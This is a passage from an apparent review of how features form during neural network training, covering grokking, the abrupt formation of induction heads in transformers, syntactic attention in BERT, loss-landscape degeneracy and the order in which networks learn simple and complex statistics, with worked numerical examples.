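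Interventions support this interpretation. Removing any one key frequency from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues turned these interventions into two measures that they could calculate at any checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls as the general solution improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies from the output, so it is low when the network relies on memorisation. The measures divide training into three phases.

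| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | Not used to define this phase | Falls | Falls sharply |

For about 8,000 epochs, the useful waves grew while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss stayed high because the memorising part of the network still added errors on new pairs. It fell when weight decay removed that part. The waves did most of their growing before test accuracy rose, but the features kept sharpening during the jump. In the clean-up phase, the weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

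This is some of the best evidence that a feature can form long before it shows in behaviour. But calculating either measure requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from the final mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. The measures also can't predict when test accuracy will jump.

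Similar hidden progress occurs before a network has fitted its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Naidu and colleagues on quiet feature learning in transformers trained on a range of algorithmic tasks. The models developed features during long plateaus, before the output loss improved, and these features causally affected the output.

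Features don't always change so far ahead of behaviour. According to Pracher and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, the tangent kernel in image classifiers that grokked moved substantially before test accuracy did, but the geometry of the activations changed at nearly the same time as test accuracy. A researcher who measures only the kernel could therefore conclude that the features formed earlier than they did.

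### Why the general solution arrives late

Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking by the efficiency of circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation. A network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it must store each new example, while the generalising circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising circuit when there is enough data, but that circuit takes longer to learn.

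This account predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a much smaller dataset, because memorising becomes more efficient. Near the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, the network should reach only partial test accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues confirmed both effects, which they called ungrokking and semi-grokking.

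Other researchers emphasized how training starts. Kumar and colleagues (2024) described grokking as a move from the lazy regime to feature learning. Pracher and colleagues reported that they could create or remove grokking by adjusting how lazy the network was, on polynomial regression, handwritten digits and modular addition. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had used the norm of the weights in a similar way. Training loss plotted against this norm is L-shaped, and test loss is U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data far from the norm at which test loss is lowest. Liu and colleagues used this analysis to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

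These accounts explain more about when a network might switch solutions than about which features it will learn. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives both from the gradients of a two-layer network, dividing learning into three stages.

At first the hidden layer is almost fixed, and the output layer learns to fit the training data from its random features. Once it has done so, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer settles at a small value, approximately

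(weight decay) × (a term that depends on the labels)

The value also shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider, so an extremely wide network would not learn features at this point. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

In the next stage, each neuron learns independently of the others by climbing what Tian calls an energy function:

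E(w) = ½ × (the squared length of Yᵀσ(Xw))

Here σ(Xw) lists the neuron's responses to all the training inputs and Y holds the labels, after subtracting averages. The energy is high when the neuron responds differently to inputs with different answers, much like the utility that Kunin and colleagues defined for dormant neurons. Tian proves that every peak of the energy is a wave with a single frequency when the task is modular addition with an odd modulus M, the neurons square their input, and the data include all possible pairs. All the peaks have the same height, M/16, so this theory, like Kunin and colleagues' theory, doesn't predict which frequencies the network will learn.

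In the last stage, the neurons are large enough to affect one another. Neurons with similar responses push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on the features that are still missing.

Tian derives scaling laws from how the peaks change when the training set contains only some of the pairs. The peaks that generalise remain if there are enough examples, but with too few, the neurons move towards peaks that only fit the training set. Tian reports that the predicted boundary between these outcomes for group arithmetic, the family of tasks that includes modular addition, matched the experiments well.

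### What weight decay leaves unlearned

Pracher and colleagues start from a similar observation that weight decay stops a network from fitting its training data exactly, but they track the tangent kernel instead of individual neurons. Their networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as c² for a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms.

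Suppose the kernel has strength Λ for a particular pattern in the answers, and weight decay has strength λ in suitable units. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the share of the pattern that remains unlearned is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

If λ = 0.01, this is 2% for a pattern with Λ = 1 but 50% for one with Λ = 0.02. A network can classify every training example correctly and still have a large residual on patterns that its features represent poorly. The residual in turn changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues approximate this for a single useful pattern by

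dΛ/dt = 2λ·[S/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

where S combines the size of the pattern in the target with how strongly its residual affects the kernel. They assume that S is positive and changes slowly. The network generalises when Λ crosses a threshold. The next table sets S = 1, starts Λ at 0.5 and puts the threshold at 0.95.

| Weight decay λ | Highest Λ the network can reach | Time to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
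| 0.001 | 0.999 | 515 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 57 |
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 30 |
| 0.06 | 0.942 | Never |

When weight decay is weak, increasing it tenfold makes the wait before generalisation about nine times shorter. If decay is too strong, the kernel can't grow enough for the network to generalise, although the network may still fit its training data. Pracher and colleagues therefore predict that the number of steps before generalisation is roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), with a cut-off when decay is too strong.

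They tested this on 7,560 small ReLU networks and 1,890 transformers, all trained on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. The times followed the predicted proportion in both, even though transformers are not homogeneous.

The map of successes and failures also had the predicted shape for the ReLU networks, but it is weaker evidence that features grew. Pracher and colleagues chose the starting value and threshold of Λ, 0.9282 and 0.9285, to fit the observed boundary. If these values were measurements, the kernel would need to grow by only 0.03%. Pracher and colleagues treat them as effective coordinates instead, so the fit supports the dependence on the settings but does not show how much the kernel changed.

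In a separate, more direct intervention, Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, each pair with the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair also had to match the kernel of an already trained network. These networks first reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500 on average, long after the extra training signal had ended, compared with step 20,200 for the others. Features that develop early can therefore bring generalisation forward. However, they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the growth of one pattern, because the trained network's kernel contained information about the structure of the task.

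### Where the explanations disagree

The accounts overlap a good deal. Tian presents the staged theory as a foundation for the circuit efficiency claim, and the spectral theory describes one way to leave the lazy regime. But the accounts differ on what should change the outcome.

Shrinking the dataset after a network has grokked tests the circuit efficiency theory, because it changes how efficiently the network can memorise the data but leaves the weights as they were. A theory based only on the initial scale of the weights gives no reason for the network to return to memorising. That theory can be tested by changing the initial scale or laziness while keeping the data and weight decay fixed. The relative efficiency of the two final circuits would stay the same, but the delay before test accuracy rises could disappear.

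Removing weight decay should matter most under the accounts of Tian and of Pracher and colleagues, because without it the signal that drives late feature learning is zero once the network has fitted the data. Tian's experiment supports this, and Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without some form of regularisation. But the dramatic example of grokking in the original paper used no weight decay.

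This counts against any claim that grokking always needs weight decay, but not necessarily against the two theories, which assume squared error. The usual classification losses still have a small gradient when every answer is right, so features could keep changing very slowly. Nanda and colleagues also mention Thilak and colleagues' proposal that instabilities in adaptive optimisers can act like regularisation. It seems likely that several mechanisms can produce the same delay and that weight decay often makes it much shorter.

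### Grokking without a neural network

A delay in generalisation doesn't by itself show that features are changing. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. They also induced it on algorithmic datasets by adding inputs that contained spurious information.

A linear model with two inputs shows why. The label equals the first input, which is 1 or −1. The second input is always 0 in the training data but randomly 1 or −1 in the test data. The useful weight starts at 0 and the useless one at 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001. After 44 steps, the useful weight is within about 1% of its final value and the model fits the training data almost perfectly. The useless weight gets no gradient from the training data, so only weight decay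 reduces it, by 0.01% per step. Until it drops below the useful weight, the second input determines every test prediction and accuracy is 50%. After about 23,000 steps, accuracy jumps to 100%.

The useful weight does not change at that moment. The delay is also proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), as in the spectral theory. Pracher and colleagues point out that other researchers have proved similar timing for linear models, so the timing alone can't distinguish feature learning from slow clean-up with fixed features. Evidence for feature learning has to come from inside the network, as it did in the modular addition study.

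Feature learning can also cause grokking without a neural network. Pracher and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025) on recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel method and rescaling the inputs with its average gradient outer product, a measure of how sensitive the predictions are to each input direction. On modular arithmetic, the machines developed structured features after their training loss had already reached zero, so the loss could not be used to track this progress. The features were matrices made of blocks in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, a structure suited to sums that wrap around.

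This result limits how much the account of turning and growing can explain. Gradient descent on layered weights can amplify useful directions, but so can a method that measures sensitivity and rescales the inputs.

### Seeds, crystals and noise

One informal description of feature formation has three stages: seeding, amplification and clean-up. Small accidental alignments between weights and data give the network many weak detectors. The more useful ones then grow at the expense of the rest, and weight decay or noise later removes what is left over. This process is often compared to a precipitation reaction. When silver nitrate and salt solutions mix, a few ions form tiny clusters of silver chloride, more ions attach to the clusters that survive, and the solid slowly rearranges into a more stable form.

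The comparison fails when it is extended to how a crystal starts. A very small cluster tends to dissolve, so it needs a random fluctuation to push it over an energy barrier. The average wait is roughly proportional to e^(B/T), where B is the height of the barrier and T is the strength of the noise. If B/T is 10, e^(B/T) is about 22,000, and halving the noise raises it to about 485 million. Without noise, the crystal never forms. In the neural network version, the fluctuations come from the randomness of small training batches.

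Most of the plateaus described so far can end without noise, because gradient descent moves weights that start even slightly off a saddle point toward lower loss. Gradient flow on the simplified parity network has no noise, yet it produces a long plateau and a sharp rise. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step and still saw all three phases of grokking.

The distribution of waiting times also suggests that training doesn't succeed by crossing a barrier by chance. Chance crossings are memoryless, so some runs should succeed very early, and repeated runs from the same starting weights should take very different amounts of time, but Barak and colleagues saw neither pattern. Power and colleagues found that noise helped their networks generalise, so it may speed up the process or affect which solution the network reaches. But some of their networks generalised without noise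 when they had enough data.

Weight decay can create something closer to a real critical size. Earlier, the simplest equation for an attention unit was dv/dt = v². With weight decay it becomes

dv/dt = v² − λv

If λ = 0.002, a unit that starts at 0.003 grows, while one that starts at 0.001 shrinks to zero. Noise could occasionally push the smaller unit above the threshold, and in that case the comparison with crystals fits. But in a network with many units, the random starting weights may already put some above the threshold.

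Much of the analogy holds without the barrier. The starting weights contain many weak seeds, and small differences between them can decide which features grow. Several final arrangements may be equally good, just as different sets of frequencies can solve modular addition. Late clean-up also matches what happened in the transformer, although networks don't always need it. In the parity task with fresh examples, there was no memorised solution to remove, and accuracy rose as soon as the useful weights were large enough to outweigh the others.

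## The sudden formation of attention circuits in transformers, from 2022

Early in training, a language model with at least two layers suddenly gets much better at using earlier text in its input. At about the same time, pairs of attention heads in different layers begin to form circuits. Researchers have since altered such circuits as they formed, which gives better evidence about causes than the timing alone.

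### Attention and the induction head

A transformer keeps a list of activations for every token in a text. To read from earlier tokens, an attention head uses its matrices to compute a query, a key and a value at each position. The product of the current position's query with another position's key is a score, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on position j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all available positions)

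If there are ten positions and one scores 3 points above the other nine, it gets 69% of the weight. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the current position's activations.

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. B is a good guess for the next token, but a single head has trouble locating it, because the key at B's position describes B and not the token before it. Two heads can solve this together. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before, which adds a record of A to the activations at B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position with that record and copies B, which makes B a more likely prediction. This works for any A and B, even if the pair never occurred in the training data.

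### A bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, including small models with one to six layers and larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The small models changed earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

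Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly improved faster. Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. It got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" up to that point in the text.

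One-layer models showed no bump, which makes sense if the two heads have to be in different layers. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how a head computes its keys:

new key at j = m·(key at j) + (1 − m)·(key at j − 1)

Training sets m, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The change gives an induction head information that normally comes from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

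Removing induction heads from trained models without fully connected layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the larger models, Olsson and colleagues had at most 15 checkpoints each and didn't remove any heads. They acknowledge that another ability could have developed during the same period, such as a more general use of earlier layers' outputs by later ones. Literal copying also can't explain how a model that has seen examples of other countries and their capitals can name a capital that isn't in the text. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy, such as attending to the matching words in a translation, but these are single examples.

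### Why the change is abrupt

A previous-token head and an induction head are of little use without each other, so they should produce an S-curve, as other interdependent components do. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reduced the circuit to a few trainable numbers. In the task, the network sees eight items with their labels, then another item whose label it has to find in the list.

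A further simplification makes the dependence easy to calculate. Let b be the strength with which each token attends to the one before it, and a the strength with which the final item attends to labels that carry a matching record. If each head chooses among 16 positions, the previous token gets a weight of p = e^b/(e^b + 15), and each other position gets q = (1 − p)/15. The correct label's record of the item is stronger than the other records by p − q, so the induction head's weight on the correct label is

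e^(a(p − q)) / (e^(a(p − q)) + 15)

| b | a | Weight on the previous token | Weight on the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 0 | 96% | 6% |
| 0 | 6 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 78% | 59% |
| 6 | 6 | 96% | 96% |

When a and b are both zero, changing only one of them does not change the weight on the correct label. The network is therefore at a saddle point, as a product of two weights is when both are zero. One attention step feeds into another, so the exponentials make the later rise even steeper. Reddy attributes the abrupt transition to these nested nonlinearities, which create cliffs in the loss.

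Before the transition, Reddy's full network improved slowly. It learned to guess one of the eight labels in the list instead of any of the 32 possible labels, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. Meanwhile, the final item attended more and more to labels in general. The transition still happened when Reddy fixed at zero the number that lets the minimal model prefer labels to items, so a change that reliably comes before the transition does not necessarily cause it. Reddy ran this experiment on the minimal model, not the full network.

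The length of the wait also depends on the data. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured it on a similar recall task and found that the plateau's length was close to

0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs in the text)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long, while doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long.

### Supplying the missing parts

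In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied some parts of the circuit ready-made and so identified the parts that delay its formation. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network couldn't memorise them. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% while it chose between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose to 99.99%.

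Training three numbers so that their product reaches 1 is a simple model of how supplying parts of a circuit should speed up its formation. If all three numbers start at 0.1, gradient flow takes 9.1 units of time to bring the product to 0.5. If one number starts at its final value of 1 instead, this takes 2.3 units. If two do, it takes 0.6 units and the plateau disappears.

From the first training step onwards, Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of chosen components in the transformer with those of a working version, a method they call clamping. The layer-2 part of the circuit has to match the image to the right record and copy the label to the output.

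| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Passing on its content, matching, copying | Similar |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching, copying | Sharper transition, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 steps |
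| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the circuit's previous-token head, matching and copying hold one another back. When they increased the number of possible labels, the circuit formed later because copying took longer to learn, while matching was learned as fast as before. Using more kinds of image slowed matching but not copying. Earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

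The network also had more induction heads than it needed. With only its strongest induction head active in layer 2, it reached 98% accuracy. Removing that head after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the remaining heads could do the same job. A removal experiment can therefore make an important head look unimportant. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with a single layer-2 head. Each network learned the task, but more slowly than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full network, as in Pinson's race between neurons, but the other heads' order by learning speed didn't match their order by strength.

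### Simpler statistics first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the network has to count how often each token followed the current one, instead of copying what followed it once. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, which chooses each token at random with probabilities that depend only on the token before it. The network therefore had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. With three possible tokens, if 2 has appeared four times and 1 followed it three times, the best estimate of the probability that 1 follows 2 is (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 57%.

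The transformers first gave every token the same probability. They then predicted tokens according to how often each had appeared in the sequence, regardless of order. Finally, they switched rapidly to predicting tokens according to how often each had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, using an induction head that attends to all the earlier matches.

Edelman and colleagues showed in a simplified model that the gradient for the first layer depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights. They used the same analysis to predict that the first layer would temporarily attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only attending to the previous token is useful. They found this pattern in real transformers too.

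Learning the simple frequencies probably delays the full circuit. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where these frequencies were uninformative, the networks learned the full solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. But in the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, learning a simple term made the next one easier to find. A simple solution can reduce the loss without supplying a part that the better solution needs.

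### Attention to syntax in BERT

A sudden change in attention can also precede a change in what a model can do. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured how well these attention patterns matched the grammatical structure of sentences. They tested the model's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

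Both measures rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the attention patterns changed first. To test whether the grammatical ability depended on them, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ·(attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows.

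| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Attention to syntax encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the attention during training tests whether learning depends on it, and the lower BLiMP score is good evidence that it helps. The order of the two rises couldn't have established this, because something else might have caused both. Removing the heads from a finished model wouldn't have settled it either, because the rest of the model has adapted to them and might fail without them even if a model trained without them would have found another solution.

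Chen and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call this attention necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models still learned a good deal of grammar. The penalty also discourages any other use of attention between related words, so it may have blocked more than syntax. Encouraging the attention left the BLiMP score unchanged, so more of it isn't enough to improve grammar.

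The effect of suppression depends on how long it lasts. Stopping it after 3,000 steps made the attention patterns appear sooner and more strongly, although the improvement in loss was no longer significant after longer training. With long suppression, attention to syntax never spiked. The suppressed models instead improved suddenly at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Ending suppression during that change produced the worst models.

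### Stages as changes in degeneracy

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe these stages in terms of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. A point in weight space is degenerate if some small changes to the weights leave the loss the same. To measure this near a minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

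V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is now the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w, it is ½ for the loss w² and ¼ for the flatter w⁴. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the volume tenfold for w² but only 3.2-fold for w⁴. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The loss (1 − ab)² has two weights but λ is only ½, because a and b can slide along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss. A lower coefficient therefore means more degeneracy, or a simpler solution.

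In Bayesian learning from n examples, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest

n × loss + λ·ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 50. The simple solution is favoured up to about 8,100 examples, after which the complex one is favoured. Hoogland and colleagues suggest by analogy that ordinary training also goes through such transitions.

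They estimated λ at checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran a noisy search through nearby weights to see how easily it found others with low loss. They treated the points where the estimate levelled off as boundaries between stages.

| Steps | What the model developed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases and the use of word position |
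| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In the 900–6,500 stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already beginning to read from and write to shared directions in activation space, before their attention patterns or the model's output measurably changed. Similarly, neurons in smaller networks turn before they have a visible effect.

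The saddle and degeneracy accounts both predict stages in which the loss falls and the solution becomes more complex, but they differ on timing. Smaller starting weights make training stay near a saddle longer. The degeneracy account's Bayesian formula doesn't include the starting weights, and its transitions depend on the number of examples. Changing the scale of the starting weights while keeping the data fixed would therefore be a useful test, although a change in timing would count only against the analogy between the Bayesian theory and training, not against the theory itself.

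The local learning coefficient (λ) fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which neither account predicts well. It also fell late in training in a second transformer, which learned linear regression from examples in its input. In the saddle theory of linear networks, solutions only become more complex. The Bayesian formula allows a fall, since a lower λ at the same loss is an improvement, but in its standard transitions λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

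The accounts may be compatible, and Hoogland and colleagues hope that degeneracy can help extend the theory of linear networks to transformers. Unlike the measures Nanda and colleagues used for grokking, theirs can detect a change without anyone knowing the mechanism beforehand. But so far the evidence that degeneracy drives development is that the two change at similar times, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work.

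## Which features come first, and why total loss can still fall smoothly, from 2023

The transformers in the previous section used word frequencies before they used word pairs or earlier text. Researchers had seen other networks learn in a similar order before they could explain why. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Kalimeris and colleagues found that training first produces an essentially linear classifier and adds complexity later. They left open why this happens and how to measure the complexity. In the same year, Rahaman and colleagues reported that networks fit patterns that vary slowly across the input before those that vary rapidly.

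Both findings describe the function the network computes. Ordering by singular value, or by the number of effective units, explains them only in some architectures. Later experiments tested the more general idea that a network first uses the simplest statistics of its training data.

### Averages before correlations

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, replaced a network's training images with artificial ones. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they drew images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs. The mean is the average image of the class, and the covariance records which pairs of pixels vary together. These artificial images contain no other information about the class. Refinetti and colleagues also used two more realistic sets made by generative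 models. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs.

| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with the correct mean and covariance | About 50 |
| From ten generative adversarial networks, one per class | About 1,000 |
| From a large diffusion model | About 2,000 |

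During the first 50 steps, information in the photographs beyond means and covariances did not affect accuracy. The matching accuracy doesn't prove that the networks computed the same function, because they could have made different mistakes. But the order of learning was consistent across several convolutional networks and vision transformers, including networks pretrained on ImageNet.

A single neuron shows where the order comes from. Refinetti and colleagues trained one to separate two classes and expanded its gradient in powers of its weights. The term that contains the class means doesn't depend on the weights, the covariance term is proportional to them, and the first term with new information beyond that is proportional to their cube. While the weights are small, the neuron therefore turns towards the difference between the class means. With labels of 1 and −1, this is the direction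 of the average of y·x, the vector towards which small neurons turned in earlier sections. It then turns towards

(within-class covariance)⁻¹ × (difference between the class means)

which gives less weight to inputs that vary a lot within a class. For example, suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two inputs have variances of 4 and 1 within each class. The first direction is (1, 1), which classifies 81% of Gaussian inputs correctly. The second is (0.25, 1), which classifies 87% correctly.

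The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so the neuron's function never becomes more complex, even though the statistics it depends on do.

### Single tokens before pairs

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They counted single tokens and adjacent pairs in the training text, then generated text that matched these counts and was otherwise as random as possible. They measured each checkpoint's loss on this text without training on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that such counts are the text equivalent of means and covariances, because they determine the corresponding averages of the token vectors.

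A small example shows what we can learn from the loss. The vocabulary has four tokens, but real text uses only A and B. These two appear equally often, and each is followed by the other 90% of the time.

| What the model has learned | Loss on real text | Loss on text that matches only the single-token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Token frequencies | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Pair frequencies | 0.47 bits | 1.74 bits |

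The loss on the artificial text falls and then rises, because the model starts to predict a pattern that this text lacks. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues found these U-shaped curves in real models. It also cites evidence that, early in training, language models develop a small subnetwork for predicting from token pairs.

The curves become harder to interpret later in training because in-context learning also affects the loss. By step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had begun to adapt to the single-token text while reading it, and it adapted to the pair-matched text after step 8,000.

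*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* raises the more basic doubt that networks may favour simple statistics only because these happen to describe the most common patterns. Changing the training data could separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost. In small synthetic tasks, the data can determine whether an ability appears at all. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning required data with items that came in bursts and a long tail of rare classes.

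### When one feature starves another

An early feature also changes how fast later ones grow. If it already predicts the answer, it shrinks the residual, and with it the gradient for any other feature that predicts the same answer. Pezeshki and colleagues studied this effect under the name gradient starvation.

Suppose the answer y is 1 or −1, the first input is always 2y and the second is always y, so either input alone is enough to predict y. With squared error, a one-layer model that starts from zero ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and the second input supplies 20% of the output. A two-layer diagonal network instead multiplies each input by a product of two weights. If the layers are balanced and both products start at 0.001, they end at 0.489 and 0.022, and the second input supplies only 2% of the output. This happens because the first product grows twice as fast in relative terms,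 and the second stops growing when the residual reaches zero. Without the first input, the same network would have learned to produce the whole output from the second.

The difference doesn't show up in the training loss. But if the first input is zero in new data, the output falls from 1 to 0.022.

The second feature can recover if the first is sometimes wrong. If the first input is −2y on a random 10% of the examples, the network still learns it first, because its average product with the answer is 1.6, compared with 1 for the second input. But the first input's errors leave a residual, so the second product keeps growing. It reaches half its final size at about t = 6.7, compared with 3.5 if the first input is absent. The first product rises above 0.3 and then shrinks to zero, which shows that a feature amplified early can later disappear.

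### Features that pull in opposite directions

Photographs contain strong but unreliable features of this kind, such as a blue sky, which usually means a plane. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) looked for groups of examples that share a strong feature but need different answers. They trained a ResNet-18 on the whole of CIFAR-10 at every step and picked out the images whose loss had just changed most. A step that lowers the loss on sky photographs with planes tends to raise it on sky photographs without them. Wheels and headlights had a similar effect on cars and trucks.

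A network with random weights already responds strongly to a large patch of blue, but it has no feature for telling a bird from a plane. It therefore learns the sky feature first, and predicts each class with a probability close to that class's share of the sky photographs. As training amplifies this feature along with better ones, the loss curves more sharply along the corresponding direction in weight space. With learning rate η and curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh = 2.1, this factor is −1.1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step, and the sky photographs of birds and those of planes take turns having a high loss.

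Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by giving the network a plain sky-coloured image throughout training. Its activations for this image grew rapidly, its predictions began to oscillate, and then the activations slowly shrank as the network came to rely on other features. The predictions of a VGG-11 trained with a very small learning rate did not oscillate, and its activations for such features kept growing. Whether an early feature later shrinks can therefore depend on the step size, which gradient flow does not model.

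Their evidence that such groups exist is strong, but their evidence for how much of training the groups explain is weaker. They sorted the images by eye without formally defining a group, and they only conjecture that opposing signals cause these instabilities.

### Weak features first

A different training rule can even reverse the usual order. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed SAM in a two-layer diagonal network with one training example, in which feature j has strength μⱼ. After a change of time scale, the product of weights for that feature grows exponentially at the rate

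2μⱼ·(1 − ρμⱼ/n)

where n increases with the size of the weights. With ordinary gradient descent, the rate is 2μⱼ, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. The table gives the rates for three features with ρ = 1.

| | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, n = 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −4.8 |
| SAM, n = 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| SAM, n = 20 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 4 | 8 |

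While the weights are small, the temporary move nearly cancels the weight on a strong feature or reverses its sign, but hardly changes the weight on a weak one. As n increases, the fastest-growing feature changes from the weakest to the strongest. The loss stays on a plateau while the weak features grow, then falls quickly once the strong ones grow fastest.

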